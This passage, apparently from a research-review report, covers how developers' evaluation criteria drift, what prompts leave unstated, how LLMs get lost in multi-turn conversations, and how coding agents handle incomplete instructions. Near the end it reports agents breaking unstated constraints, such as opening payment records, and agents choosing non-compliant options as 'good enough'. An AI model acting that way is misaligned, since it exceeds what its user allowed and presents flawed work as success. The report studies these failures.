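The developer's own grades decide which outputs count as good and bad, so the score makes sense only if those grades hold still.

### Nine developers and a hundred tweets

The researchers recruited nine people who had built products with language models and gave each up to 40 minutes with EvalGen. They supplied a prompt for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to pick out up to three well-known entities from a tweet, excluding hashtags, and describe each in a sentence. Participants could look through the model's answers for 100 tweets.

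The nine participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they found out what their criteria were by grading. Five of them sounded unsure as they graded, saying things like "I guess". Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of them said this revealed rules that weren't in the prompt. But grading first didn't solve this problem, because people kept refining their criteria as they graded more, and some went back to change earlier grades.

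Participants' criteria drifted in two ways. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't anticipated, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began with a rule that every entity must be a proper noun, and marked an output as bad if it contained a single exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that *most* entities be proper nouns. The same five participants showed both kinds of drift.

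Suppose a developer grades ten outputs under the strict rule and marks five as bad. Under the relaxed rule, only two of those five are bad. A check that applies the relaxed rule perfectly will reject those two, so against the old grades its coverage is 40% and its alignment score is 57%. If the developer regrades the outputs under the relaxed rule, the same check scores 100%. A low score can therefore mean that the check is wrong or that the grades are out of date.

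One of the two people who relaxed the rule also gave two outputs bad grades without believing they were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. The researchers note that this may be good practice for someone labelling data. But anyone who later uses the grades to train a model or choose a check will mistake these two for the person's opinion of the outputs.

The rule about hashtags caused a different problem. One participant thought that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model shouldn't list Nike at all. Another wanted the model to list Nike without the hash sign. Both got the same check, code that looked for the "#" character. It suited the second participant but not the first. More grading by the first wouldn't have improved the check, because all the candidate checks were based on the same misreading of the rule. That participant had worked out what they meant by it only after grading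 several outputs. A third participant, who hadn't decided about hashtags either, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Shankar and colleagues supplied the task because the participants' own work might have been confidential. But people with a borrowed task have no customers to satisfy and little reason to have decided about hashtags beforehand, so their criteria may have drifted more than they would have on a product they knew well. Participants also had only forty minutes, and their criteria might have settled with another hour.

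The researchers doubt that more time would settle the participants' criteria. The participants were fitting their criteria to the behaviour of one model, so a new model or an edited prompt could change the criteria again. The study had only nine participants, but *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which describes a tool for scoring with language models, already takes criteria drift for granted and faults other tools for making users state their criteria up front.

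### Criteria written before and after seeing answers

The two developers who went from "all" to "most" may have realised from the outputs that they had never needed every entity to be a proper noun. Or they may have lowered their standard after seeing what GPT-3.5 could manage, in which case the outputs changed what they wanted.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise this doubt in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They recruited five dietitians and five maths teachers as experts, along with ten lay people who had had help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each participant worked through three prompts, such as a request for dietary advice from a woman with Crohn's disease. They read each prompt and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers from different language models and spent about 15 minutes refining their criteria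 or adding more. Five language models also wrote criteria at both stages.

The experts used much of their specialist knowledge before they saw any answers. For example, dietitians set limits for added sugar in breakfast cereal. After seeing answers, the experts paid more attention to presentation. The dietitians initially wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but they wrote an average of 4.2 each afterwards.

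Some of the late criteria seem to be what this report calls unexpressed preferences. When one answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, she added, "Should not include paleo diet; should not include carb cycling". She presumably held that view before the study but hadn't thought to write it down until she read the answer.

Other late criteria are harder to classify. One answer began by saying that a cereal was a poor choice for the person asking, and a dietitian then added a criterion that answers should say this "right away". She may always have wanted dietary advice to start with a verdict, or she may have liked the example in front of her and turned it into a rule. The researchers found that experts, lay people and language models all wrote criteria about features the answers already had, so their lists grew more alike. They ask whether this is drift or closer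 to *overfitting*, which is when a machine-learning model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and then does badly on new ones.

The language models make the worry more serious. If GPT-4o adds bullet points to its criteria after seeing some, that isn't evidence of an earlier preference. If a language model can produce a plausible new criterion by describing the answers in front of it, a person could too, and the criterion needn't reflect anything they wanted beforehand.

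The study's design limits what we can conclude from this. The researchers asked participants to refine or add criteria, which encourages people to find something to add. Everyone who worked on a prompt also read the same three answers, so people may have converged because the answers influenced them or because most people like clear headings when they see them. Some apparent losses of interest may not be real, either. Dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions before seeing the answers and 0.6 afterwards, but the second figure counts only new and revised criteria, and the dietitians had no need to repeat criteria they had already written.

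Szymanski and colleagues recommend collecting experts' criteria before showing them any output, as teachers are often advised to write a marking scheme before reading students' work. Shankar and colleagues also draw on teaching, but they point out that instructors often update their marking schemes as they see which mistakes students make. Writing the scheme first keeps the first few essays from influencing the standard, and revising it later lets teachers account for mistakes they didn't foresee. Developers could keep both versions, so that they know which criteria people wrote before seeing any output.

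### How much people's grades vary anyway

A person can also change a grade without changing their standards. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to ask people to judge the same thing twice, as Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) did in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*.

Sixty-three researchers at Duke University each rated seven research ideas in their own field. Six came from a language model and one from a recent paper by other people. After a median of 23 days, the participants rated a second set of seven, not knowing that it would include the same human-written idea. Since that idea hadn't changed, any change in its rating had to come from the person or the circumstances.

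The repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher the second time, on a scale from 0 to 10. The plausible range runs from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01, so this isn't clear evidence that people became more generous. It is clearer that individual ratings were unsteady. The researchers calculate that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the person's opinion had changed. Someone who rates an idea 5 and later rates it 8 may not have changed their mind.

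Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much weight participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity, and found no significant change between the rounds. They conclude that what scientists value stayed stable while their overall leniency drifted. The apparent stability is encouraging, although a study with 63 people could easily miss modest shifts in those weights. The drift in leniency is less certain because it could be due to chance.

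Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned a language-model judge on each participant's first set of ratings and used it to choose the second set of AI ideas. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the idea repeated unchanged in both rounds gained 0.44. After subtracting each person's change in rating for the repeated idea, the researchers found a difference of −0.16, with a plausible range from −0.77 to 0.45. They say that the gains vanished, but it would be safer to say that the study can't show whether there were any. Without the repeated idea, they would have had no reason to doubt the 0.29-point increase.

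EvalGen had no such control. Some participants who changed an earlier grade may have revised their standard, and others may just have reconsidered a borderline case.

### Two bets worth the same

Psychologists were arguing about whether people already hold preferences or form them when asked long before anyone graded a language model's output. Paul Slovic's review of the research, *The Construction of Preference* (1995), opens with a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence shows that preferences are like the third umpire's pitches, at least when decisions are complex or unfamiliar: people form them by judging.

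Much of that evidence concerns *preference reversal*, in which people rank two options one way when asked one question and the opposite way when asked another. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated it on the floor of a Las Vegas casino with pairs of bets like this one, where each chip was worth 25 cents:

| Bet | If you win | If you lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11/12 chance of gaining 12 chips | 1/12 chance of losing 24 chips | +9 chips |
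| Long shot | 2/12 chance of gaining 79 chips | 10/12 chance of losing 5 chips | +9 chips |

Gamblers first chose whether they would rather play a safe bet or a long shot. Later they named the lowest price they would sell each one for. They chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% of the time they priced the long shot higher. Even among people who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

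This inconsistency can cost money. Suppose a gambler would rather play the safe bet than the long shot, but values the safe bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. A dealer can sell her the long shot for 12, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 8. She is 4 chips poorer, hasn't played either bet, and has no more reason to refuse the next round than the first.

Slovic argues that people focus on different things when answering the two questions. When they set a price, they seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough, so a prize of 79 chips raises the price they set. When they choose between bets, they focus more on the chance of winning. If he is right, there should be fewer reversals when the prizes aren't money, because a price in dollars no longer matches the prize as closely. When researchers used prizes such as a dinner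 for two or a week's pass to the cinema, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

Economists tried hard to get rid of the effect, since most economic theory assumes that people have a stable ranking. David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible flaws in the original experiments, corrected for them, and still found reversals. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results, and lost heavily for being inconsistent.

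The two bets above have the same average result, so people had little reason to prefer either one, and a small push was enough to decide their choice. The way of asking also matters when the options differ in more important ways. In another study Slovic describes, people compared two road-safety programmes. One saved more lives but cost more per life saved, and 67% of people chose it. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

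If researchers can get 67% or 4% depending on the question, neither figure clearly measures what people want. A company that collects feedback on its model also has to choose what to ask. It might ask people to pick the better of two answers, score each answer out of ten, or write down rules. Slovic's review gives good reason to expect that these methods will sometimes produce different rankings of the same answers, even if nobody changes their mind.

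This also suggests another explanation for what happened with EvalGen. "Every entity must be a proper noun" is an easy rule to write without looking at an output. Someone grading a particular list has to weigh one odd entry against two good ones, and may decide that the list is fine. The two participants may therefore have been strict about the general rule and lenient about particular lists from the start, and noticed the conflict only because using EvalGen involved both writing criteria and grading outputs.

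### Drawing robots after seeing robots

An early example can cause what designers call *design fixation*, which means sticking to a set of ideas, often without noticing, in a way that limits what one comes up with. In one experiment, David Jansson and Steven Smith gave people a design problem with or without a sample solution. Both groups produced similar numbers of designs, but the designs from people who had seen the sample looked more like it.

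In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether an image generator increases or reduces design fixation. They recruited 60 people with some experience of visual design, mostly students, and gave them 20 minutes to sketch as many ideas as possible for the avatar of a chatbot meant to be kind, loving, caring and intelligent. The brief included an example picture of a cute robot, with 14 features that the researchers could look for in the sketches. Twenty people worked without help, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use Midjourney.

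The people who used Midjourney copied more of the example. They copied about 4.9 of the 14 features in a typical sketch, compared with 4.6 for people who used image search and 3.3 for people who had no help. These figures are converted from the statistical scale the researchers used. The difference between Midjourney and image search is tiny compared with the uncertainty, so the experiment provides good evidence that people who look for pictures stay closer to the example, but little evidence that AI pictures are worse than other pictures.

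The study's summary also says that people using Midjourney produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than people without help. The evidence for this is weaker. The researchers' model gives a 76% probability that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches and an 86% probability that it reduced their variety. The loss of originality was more certain, but the researchers call it negligible.

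The prompts help explain the copying. They averaged 3.5 words, and 44% contained a word from the brief. More than half contained "robot", "chatbot" or a misspelling of it. Midjourney produced humanoid robots in 44% of the images, and people sketched those. One participant said of the images, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it a little bit". Sketches shared more features with the example when the images just before them did (a correlation of 0.56). That doesn't prove that the images caused the copying, because someone already set on drawing robots would also ask Midjourney for them.

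A few people avoided copying the example but fixated on something else. One typed "goddess", saw a set of women's faces, and drew three similar faces in a row. She did well by the study's main measure because her sketches had little in common with the example robot. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this *fixation displacement*. This matters when reading prompt logs, because someone who has fixated on the model's first suggestion will ask for small variations on it, and so will someone who has found what they wanted.

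Midjourney's pictures may also be too polished for this stage of the work. Lin, Kittur and colleagues (2025) spent a day with seven professional designers from a car company while planning *Inkspire*, a sketching tool. The designers complained that AI images look "too complete" and that they often felt they could only accept or discard a design. Inkspire turns each generated picture back into a faint rough sketch that the designer can draw over. People who tried it found it more inspiring and better for exploring ideas than a standard tool that turns sketches into images. But Inkspire also suggested analogies, such as a tortoise for a "protective" car, and made a new picture after every pen stroke, so the comparison doesn't show that the rough sketches made the difference.

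The results of a more recent experiment seem to conflict with this. For *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 36 people design social media advertisements for a research group, once with generative AI and once without. Five members of the research group and 155 online volunteers judged the designs without knowing which were made with AI. Both sets of judges rated the AI-assisted designs as more creative and more unconventional.

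However, the two experiments measured different things. Fu and colleagues' judges rated how unusual each advertisement looked, while Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues counted features that people had copied from an example. An advertisement can look unusual and still follow the first picture the model offered. The judges found the AI-assisted designs more unusual but no more useful, and the research group, which knew what it needed, didn't think they fitted its brand any better.

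### How to tell whether a preference was there before

Asking people directly is the obvious test, but they may misremember, as some of Kim and colleagues' participants may have done. The question can also suggest an answer. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) interviewed people who had designed office chairs with AI, but avoided the term "design fixation" and asked about the experience in other ways.

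An experiment could better test whether outputs change people's criteria by varying which outputs they see. Suppose 200 bakers want a logo. Half look at logos of loaves with smiling faces, the other half look at logos of ears of wheat, and each baker then writes down what a good logo must have. If the two groups list similar criteria, the pictures had little influence.

If the groups differ, the pictures may have changed what people want, or only reminded them of different things. For example, a dietitian who sees the paleo diet in an answer bans it, and one who doesn't see it may never mention it, but both would ban it if asked. To tell which happened, the researchers should show each group the other group's pictures and ask again. If the first pictures only reminded people of things they already wanted, the two groups should now agree. If the bakers who saw faces first still want faces,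 the order of the pictures has shaped their preference.

The experiment would also need a third group who look at the same pictures twice, to show how much people's answers vary when nothing has changed. It should measure preferences in more than one way. None of the studies above allows this comparison, because Szymanski and colleagues showed everyone the same answers to each prompt, and Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues' participants generated their own pictures.

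The answer will often be a bit of both. The baker may have wanted customers to feel welcome for as long as she has owned the shop. She may have started liking the idea of a loaf with a smile only this afternoon, when Midjourney showed her one. If she had seen different pictures, she would still want customers to feel welcome, but she probably wouldn't want the smiling loaf.

A preference can be real even if it formed this afternoon. People often acquire tastes from what they see, and someone who has just come to like a smiling-loaf logo may be delighted with it for years. Slovic and two colleagues argued that researchers who ask people to value something unfamiliar, such as a wetland, should think of themselves as architects building a defensible answer rather than archaeologists digging one up. But helping people build a preference requires showing them more than one option. If an image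 model mostly shows smiling loaves to people who ask for a friendly bakery logo, many of them will come to like and choose that design. A company that trains its next model on those choices will see satisfaction go up, but it will partly be measuring the last model's influence on people's tastes.

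## Requirements that prompts leave out, and what models do about them

People rarely write down all their standards, even when those standards never change, and the model has to handle the unstated ones. Chat logs don't show what people left out, so some researchers write a complete list of requirements and then withhold some of them from the model.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did this for the prompts that software developers build into their products. While someone chatting with a model can object to a bad answer and try again, a developer's prompt has to work for thousands of strangers, who will often be the first to notice that something is missing.

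Their example is a trip adviser. The developer instructs the model to give personal recommendations in a friendly, enthusiastic tone, to clarify ambiguous preferences, and not to handle bookings. A customer asks for a seven-day trip to China in July, and the model suggests Beijing, Xi'an and Shanghai. The prompt doesn't mention visas or summer weather, so the reply may not either, and the customer could arrive without a required visa. The developer may never have thought about visas, but would surely have said yes if asked whether the adviser should mention them, so this is closer to an unexpressed preference than an unformed one.

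### Ten requirements stated, ten left out

The researchers chose three tasks: planning trips, describing products for an online shop, and explaining code. They collected possible requirements from published prompts. They also had GPT-4o brainstorm ways each task could go wrong and look for gaps in smaller models' answers. Three people per task marked the requirements they thought important. The final list had 20 requirements for each task.

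Each test prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, in rotation, so every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. The researchers ran the prompts on GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. They used short programs or an LLM judge to check the answers against all 20 requirements. A person reviewed 1,095 of the verdicts and agreed with 95.6%.

In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. But leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average, and by as much as 93.1%. The success rate depended heavily on the kind of requirement:

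| Kind of requirement | Cases in which models almost always met it unstated |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Taken from published prompts | 65.2% |
| Applies to every answer | 53.2% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies only in some situations | 22.9% |
| Found by examining models' mistakes | 21.5% |

(The categories overlap, since a requirement about content may also apply only in some situations.)

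Models often put a summary at the top or avoid special characters without being told to, probably because so many people like this that companies train models to do it. But only five of the 60 requirements concern format, so the 70.7% figure for format could easily change with a different five. The figure for conditional requirements, such as warning about weather that could disrupt a planned activity, is based on 24 requirements. It probably overstates how well the models do, because the judge counted a conditional requirement as met whenever it didn't apply. For example, a trip adviser that never mentions visas would be counted as meeting a requirement to mention them on every domestic trip.

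The overall 41.1% also depends on how the researchers built their list. They found 25 of the requirements by looking for what smaller models had missed, and the tested models often missed them too. A list made only from published prompts would have made models look much better at guessing. No real developer took part, so some of these requirements might have been details the product's owner would have left open.

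### Guesses that change with the model

A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop doing so after an update. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3, and found that compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to make product descriptions easy to skim.

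A developer who noticed this might add "make it easy to skim" to the prompt. They had wanted that in May too, but had got it without asking. Although only the model had changed, someone reading the prompt's history would see a new requirement in August and might think the developer's preferences had changed.

The 65.2% in the table means that models usually met the requirements developers had written down, even when the researchers left those requirements out of the prompt. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers struggle to identify what they need to state. That is partly right, but a developer can also sensibly include a redundant line in case the next update makes it necessary, or may have kept it from a prompt for an older model that needed it. Either way, a prompt is a poor guide to what matters most to its author, who may spell out things the model does anyway and omit things it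 often gets wrong.

Finding the omissions by reading outputs takes a lot of reading. Suppose a requirement applies to a share r of requests, the model violates it in a share v of those, and the developer notices a violation with probability n. To have a probability s of finding the problem, the developer must read this many outputs:

N = ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − r × v × n)

If visas matter for 20% of requests and the model omits them in half of those cases, a developer who always notices the omission needs to check 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of catching it, or 59 if they notice it only half the time. Someone who tests a prompt in a single conversation, as many non-experts do, has at most a 10% chance of catching it.

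### Why not write everything down?

A longer prompt can state the missing requirements, but models meet a smaller share of requirements when a prompt contains many of them. When a prompt stated just one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%.

If an answer meets or misses each of the 19 requirements independently, an 85% chance on each gives it a 5% chance of meeting them all, compared with 78% if each requirement were as reliable as it is alone. Failures probably cluster in practice, so 5% is likely too low, but most answers would still miss at least one requirement.

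Stating one requirement can make a model worse at meeting another. Yang and colleagues count two requirements as conflicting if stating one lowers the model's accuracy on the other by more than 5%, and 11.4% of pairs meet that standard. For example, asking for an explanation that a near-beginner can follow conflicts with asking for a description of the code's error handling. The code task also has a 500-word limit, which gets harder to meet with every extra thing to explain. Other losses can't be explained this way. GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples when it had many other instructions to follow, apparently because it neglected that requirement.

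A list of requirements doesn't include a decision about which matters more when two conflict, and the developer may not have made that decision yet. They might want every explanation to be both simple and complete until they see one that is complete but unreadable. Writing down more of their unexpressed preferences can therefore reveal that they haven't decided how to rank them.

The paper's results don't quite support its claim that stating every requirement is an "anti-pattern". In two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, models met 83.6% of stated requirements and 59.5% of unstated ones, so a prompt that states half the list would get about 72% of it met. When the prompt stated 19 requirements, models met 78.5% of them, which still puts the average for the whole list at nearly 78%. The comparison is rough because the figures may cover different models, but it suggests that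 the long prompt works better overall, even though models meet each requirement less often than they would if it were stated alone.

### Choosing what to state

If a model meets some requirements without being told and follows long lists less reliably, a developer might do best to state only the requirements that need stating. With 19 requirements there are 524,288 possible selections, too many to test. Yang and colleagues looked for the selection that gave the highest average accuracy on all the requirements, including those left out of the prompt. Their program used earlier results to choose which selections to try next, and could test only nine prompts.

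When applied to long prompts on Llama 3.3, this raised accuracy by 3.8% and made the prompts about 43% shorter. The researchers also adapted an existing prompt-rewriting tool to receive a score for meeting the requirements. This version raised accuracy by 5.8%, mostly by merging related requirements and putting them in a better order.

Most of the improvement came from product descriptions and explanations of code. Trip advice gained less than one percentage point with either method, well within the variation between prompts. Giving the rewriting tool specific feedback may not have been essential, because on the code task the original tool did almost as well when the researchers spent the same amount of money on extra attempts.

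Both methods also treat all requirements as equally important. An adviser that forgets visas but sounds more enthusiastic could get the same score as one that remembers visas but sounds less enthusiastic, even though travellers would prefer the second. More fundamentally, a program can only choose from requirements that somebody has already listed, so the developer has to think of visas before the program can decide whether the prompt needs to mention them.

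### One instruction, five messages

People in a chat seldom write 19 requirements at once. They mention some, look at the answer, and add more. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model receives the same information a piece at a time rather than in a single prompt.

One of their instructions is a school arithmetic problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. The researchers split it into five short messages:

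1. How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He is trying to get to 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The problem looks complete after the fourth message, and the answer is three hours. The fifth message changes the answer to five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12 in that time. A model that has already explained at length why the answer is three hours then has to abandon that reasoning.

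A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, knew the whole instruction from the start but revealed at most one piece of it per message. It chose the piece that best fitted the conversation, so that it could answer the model's questions. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. The researchers compared this *sharded* version with two single-message versions. *Full* gave the original instruction, and *Concat* gave the same pieces as a bulleted list. If the rewording had lost information, models would do worse on Concat too.

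They took about 100 instructions for each of six tasks and ran each one ten times per version on 15 models. Here are the average scores for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest:

| Task | Full | Concat | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands for other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
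| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models and tasks, scores were 39% lower in the sharded version than with the full instruction, while Concat kept 95.1% of the original performance. The sharded scores were lower despite a scoring advantage, because a model could answer after every message and the researchers counted its best attempt.

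The simulated user's intent was complete before the first message and never changed, and the model had all of it by the last message. So the failures that remained at the end were model errors. A real person facing these errors would have to keep prompting with nothing new to add.

### Ability and reliability

Laban and colleagues split the drop into a loss of *aptitude* and a rise in *unreliability*. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of an instruction's scores across the ten runs, roughly how well the model does in a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In the sharded version, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average good run fell from 83 to 71 and the average bad run from 70 to 20.

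This contrast is partly a result of how aptitude and unreliability are measured. Four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem in all ten runs, its aptitude is 100 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves the problem in only three, its aptitude is still 100 but its unreliability is also 100. A fall in the success rate from 100% to 30% therefore counts entirely as lost reliability. The split does show that the models could usually still solve the problem in some runs, but that is little help to someone who runs it only once.

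The researchers trace the bad runs to several behaviors. Models gave complete answers too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then built on those answers instead of starting over. They gave less weight to messages in the middle of the conversation. They also wrote long replies, and having more of their own text in the conversation may have led them to confuse their assumptions with the user's requirements.

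The best evidence that earlier answers do harm comes from a fourth version, called *Recap*. If the sharded conversation ended in failure, the user listed all the pieces again in one last message and asked for another try. On the four right-or-wrong tasks, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 59.1% to 76.6%, correcting about 43% of the failures. Given the same list in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o failed only 9.1% of the time. Even if all of those failures were on problems it had also failed in the sharded conversation, a fresh start would have corrected at least 78% of the original failures. The last message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation must have made its answers worse.

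Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message helped less, raising GPT-4o's score to 65.3%. Reducing the randomness in the model's output didn't solve the problem either. In the 2026 version of the paper, Laban and colleagues add that warning the model to expect an incomplete, multi-message request improved scores by only 1%. They advise users to have the model gather all their requirements into one prompt, then paste that prompt into a new conversation. This is good advice, though the new conversation will look like a request that succeeded on the first try.

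The experiment is weaker evidence of how often real users have this problem. Real users forget things, change their minds and lose patience, which might make the problem worse, as the researchers expect. But real users can also tell the model to ignore an earlier answer, which the simulated user had little reason to do. All six tasks call for a fairly definite answer, so the results may not apply to designing a logo or writing a wedding toast, where an early draft can help someone decide what they want.

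### What has changed since

The models in this experiment are now old. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, explain that the committee discussed the models' age before giving the paper an award and considered its conclusions still relevant. A later rerun supports those conclusions. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the six tasks on newer models, and the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python, a substantial improvement. The rerun dates from February 2026, so it doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or other models that came out later that year.

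Results from similar experiments vary more. *SCB* (2026) split instructions into pieces for models that converse by voice, and four commercial systems scored 5 to 25 percentage points lower than when they heard all the pieces at once. A fifth system, LEGO, scored 77.5% either way, so the loss isn't inevitable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) split 750 questions for systems that look up documents before answering. For some of these systems, much of the loss came from rewording the question as a list of clues, before any conversation took place. The Concat version is therefore an essential control, because comparing the original prompt directly with the conversation would attribute too much of the loss to the conversation.

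*ToolTurns* (2026), a test from November, shows how hard it is to measure this in more natural dialogues. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. The six-point drop isn't a clean measure of getting lost, because the follow-ups were different requests and the LLM judge didn't have access to evidence the model had gathered earlier in the dialogue, so it may have marked down answers that were fine.

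Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users express and what models understand, rather than to a lack of ability. It argues that larger models won't close the gap, and adds a second model that turns the user's messages into explicit instructions. The aptitude results fit this explanation, since models often can solve the problem, but the claim about larger models looks too pessimistic. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Chen, Wu and Leskovec closed most of the gap with training alone. They used one model as both teacher and student. The teacher saw the whole instruction, while the student saw it in pieces and learned to respond as the teacher did. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

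That result suggests that models get lost largely because they have had too little training on this kind of conversation. It doesn't show that the trained models would handle a user who changes their mind, because the teacher needs a complete instruction, and a user who hasn't decided what they want can't supply one.

### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

An agent that writes software may work for hours before anyone looks at the result, so a wrong guess at the start can waste much of that work. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current models on 100 tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each original client had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client who knew all the requirements, and then built the software without further contact. An attempt counted as a pass only if the software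 passed every test. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, at 67%.

The researchers ran two of the models under three conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks when it couldn't ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it received all the requirements at the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Letting the models ask questions closed more than half of the gap in pass rates between incomplete and complete requests, but each model still failed about a quarter of the tasks when it had all the requirements.

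The 5% and 6% figures overstate how badly agents guess. To run automatic tests, the researchers had to settle details such as how to start the program and what form its output takes. An agent that guessed differently would fail, even though a real client might accept any sensible choice. The researchers also told agents to ask about such details, so the study doesn't show how often they would have asked unprompted.

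Li and colleagues also found that when the original clients left requirements out of their first request, they revealed an average of 69.2% of them in the first quarter of the correspondence. Some clients had presumably forgotten to mention something, and others may have thought of it only after seeing the work. The benchmark can't capture the second group, because the researchers kept only the final version of any requirement a client changed. The simulated client therefore starts with requirements that took the real client weeks to settle.

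*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) covers requirements that arrive while the work is under way. Agents implemented a new request on the first attempt in 77.3% of cases. When a stage of the work failed its checks and the agent received a report of what was wrong, it made the stage fully correct within two revisions only 15.4% of the time. Of the requirements that had already worked, 11.4% failed a later check. A user may then have to ask again for something they already had, and in a log this looks much like someone changing their mind.

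Agents sometimes break a stated requirement because of an unstated one that they have made up. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) calls this kind of lapse *specification satisficing*, in which an agent considers an option that meets the requirement, then chooses one that doesn't and treats it as good enough. In the paper's example, the agent considers applying new data only to the fields that had failed, which would have been right. It then chooses differently to preserve an error, although nothing in the task suggests that anyone wanted this.

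Huang, Li and colleagues (*AM-Bench*, 2026) compared what happens when different parts of an instruction are missing. They took 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder, and removed the goal, the context or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do, such as which files it may open). They ran five models in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, for 20,160 runs across all versions.

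| Missing from the instructions | Task completed | Completed without breaking a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Without a goal, most agents got stuck, which at least tells the user that something is wrong. Removing the constraints didn't make them finish less often, but every completed run broke a rule that the user hadn't mentioned. An agent can't be expected to obey every rule it has never seen, so this result partly reflects how the researchers designed the tasks. In this report's terms, these aren't model errors, because the prompt didn't state the rule, though the user would still mind.

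Agents seldom asked for clarification. Averaged over the incomplete versions, they asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in about 10% with each of the other three. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to those questions would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. An agent has an obvious reason to ask about a missing goal, but it can finish the work without noticing that a prohibition is missing. Models that did well with complete instructions did not always do well with incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models ranked highest with full information but fourth and fifth out of five, on average, without it.

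Suppose the baker asks an agent to email her regular customers about a new loaf, and doesn't think to tell it to stay out of her payment records. The agent opens the records to work out who the regulars are, then sends a good email. She sees that the email went out and has no reason to prompt the agent again, so the task looks successful in her log.

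## Training a model to help people find out what they want

Developers can train a model to ask about missing details instead of guessing. This training usually assumes the person has an answer. A baker who already wants ochre can say so when asked, but one who hasn't thought about colour can only say they don't know, or make up an answer so the work can continue.

Ordinary training on comparisons gives a model little reason to ask questions. A rater choosing between a finished logo and a question will tend to pick the logo, even if the question would have led to a better logo two messages later.

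### Rewarding a reply for what follows it

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tried to fix this by scoring each reply on the conversation that comes after it. The model proposes a reply, and a simulated user carries on the conversation for up to two more turns. The researchers do this three times for each reply and average the results:

score of a reply = average of (success at the task + engagement − a penalty for length)

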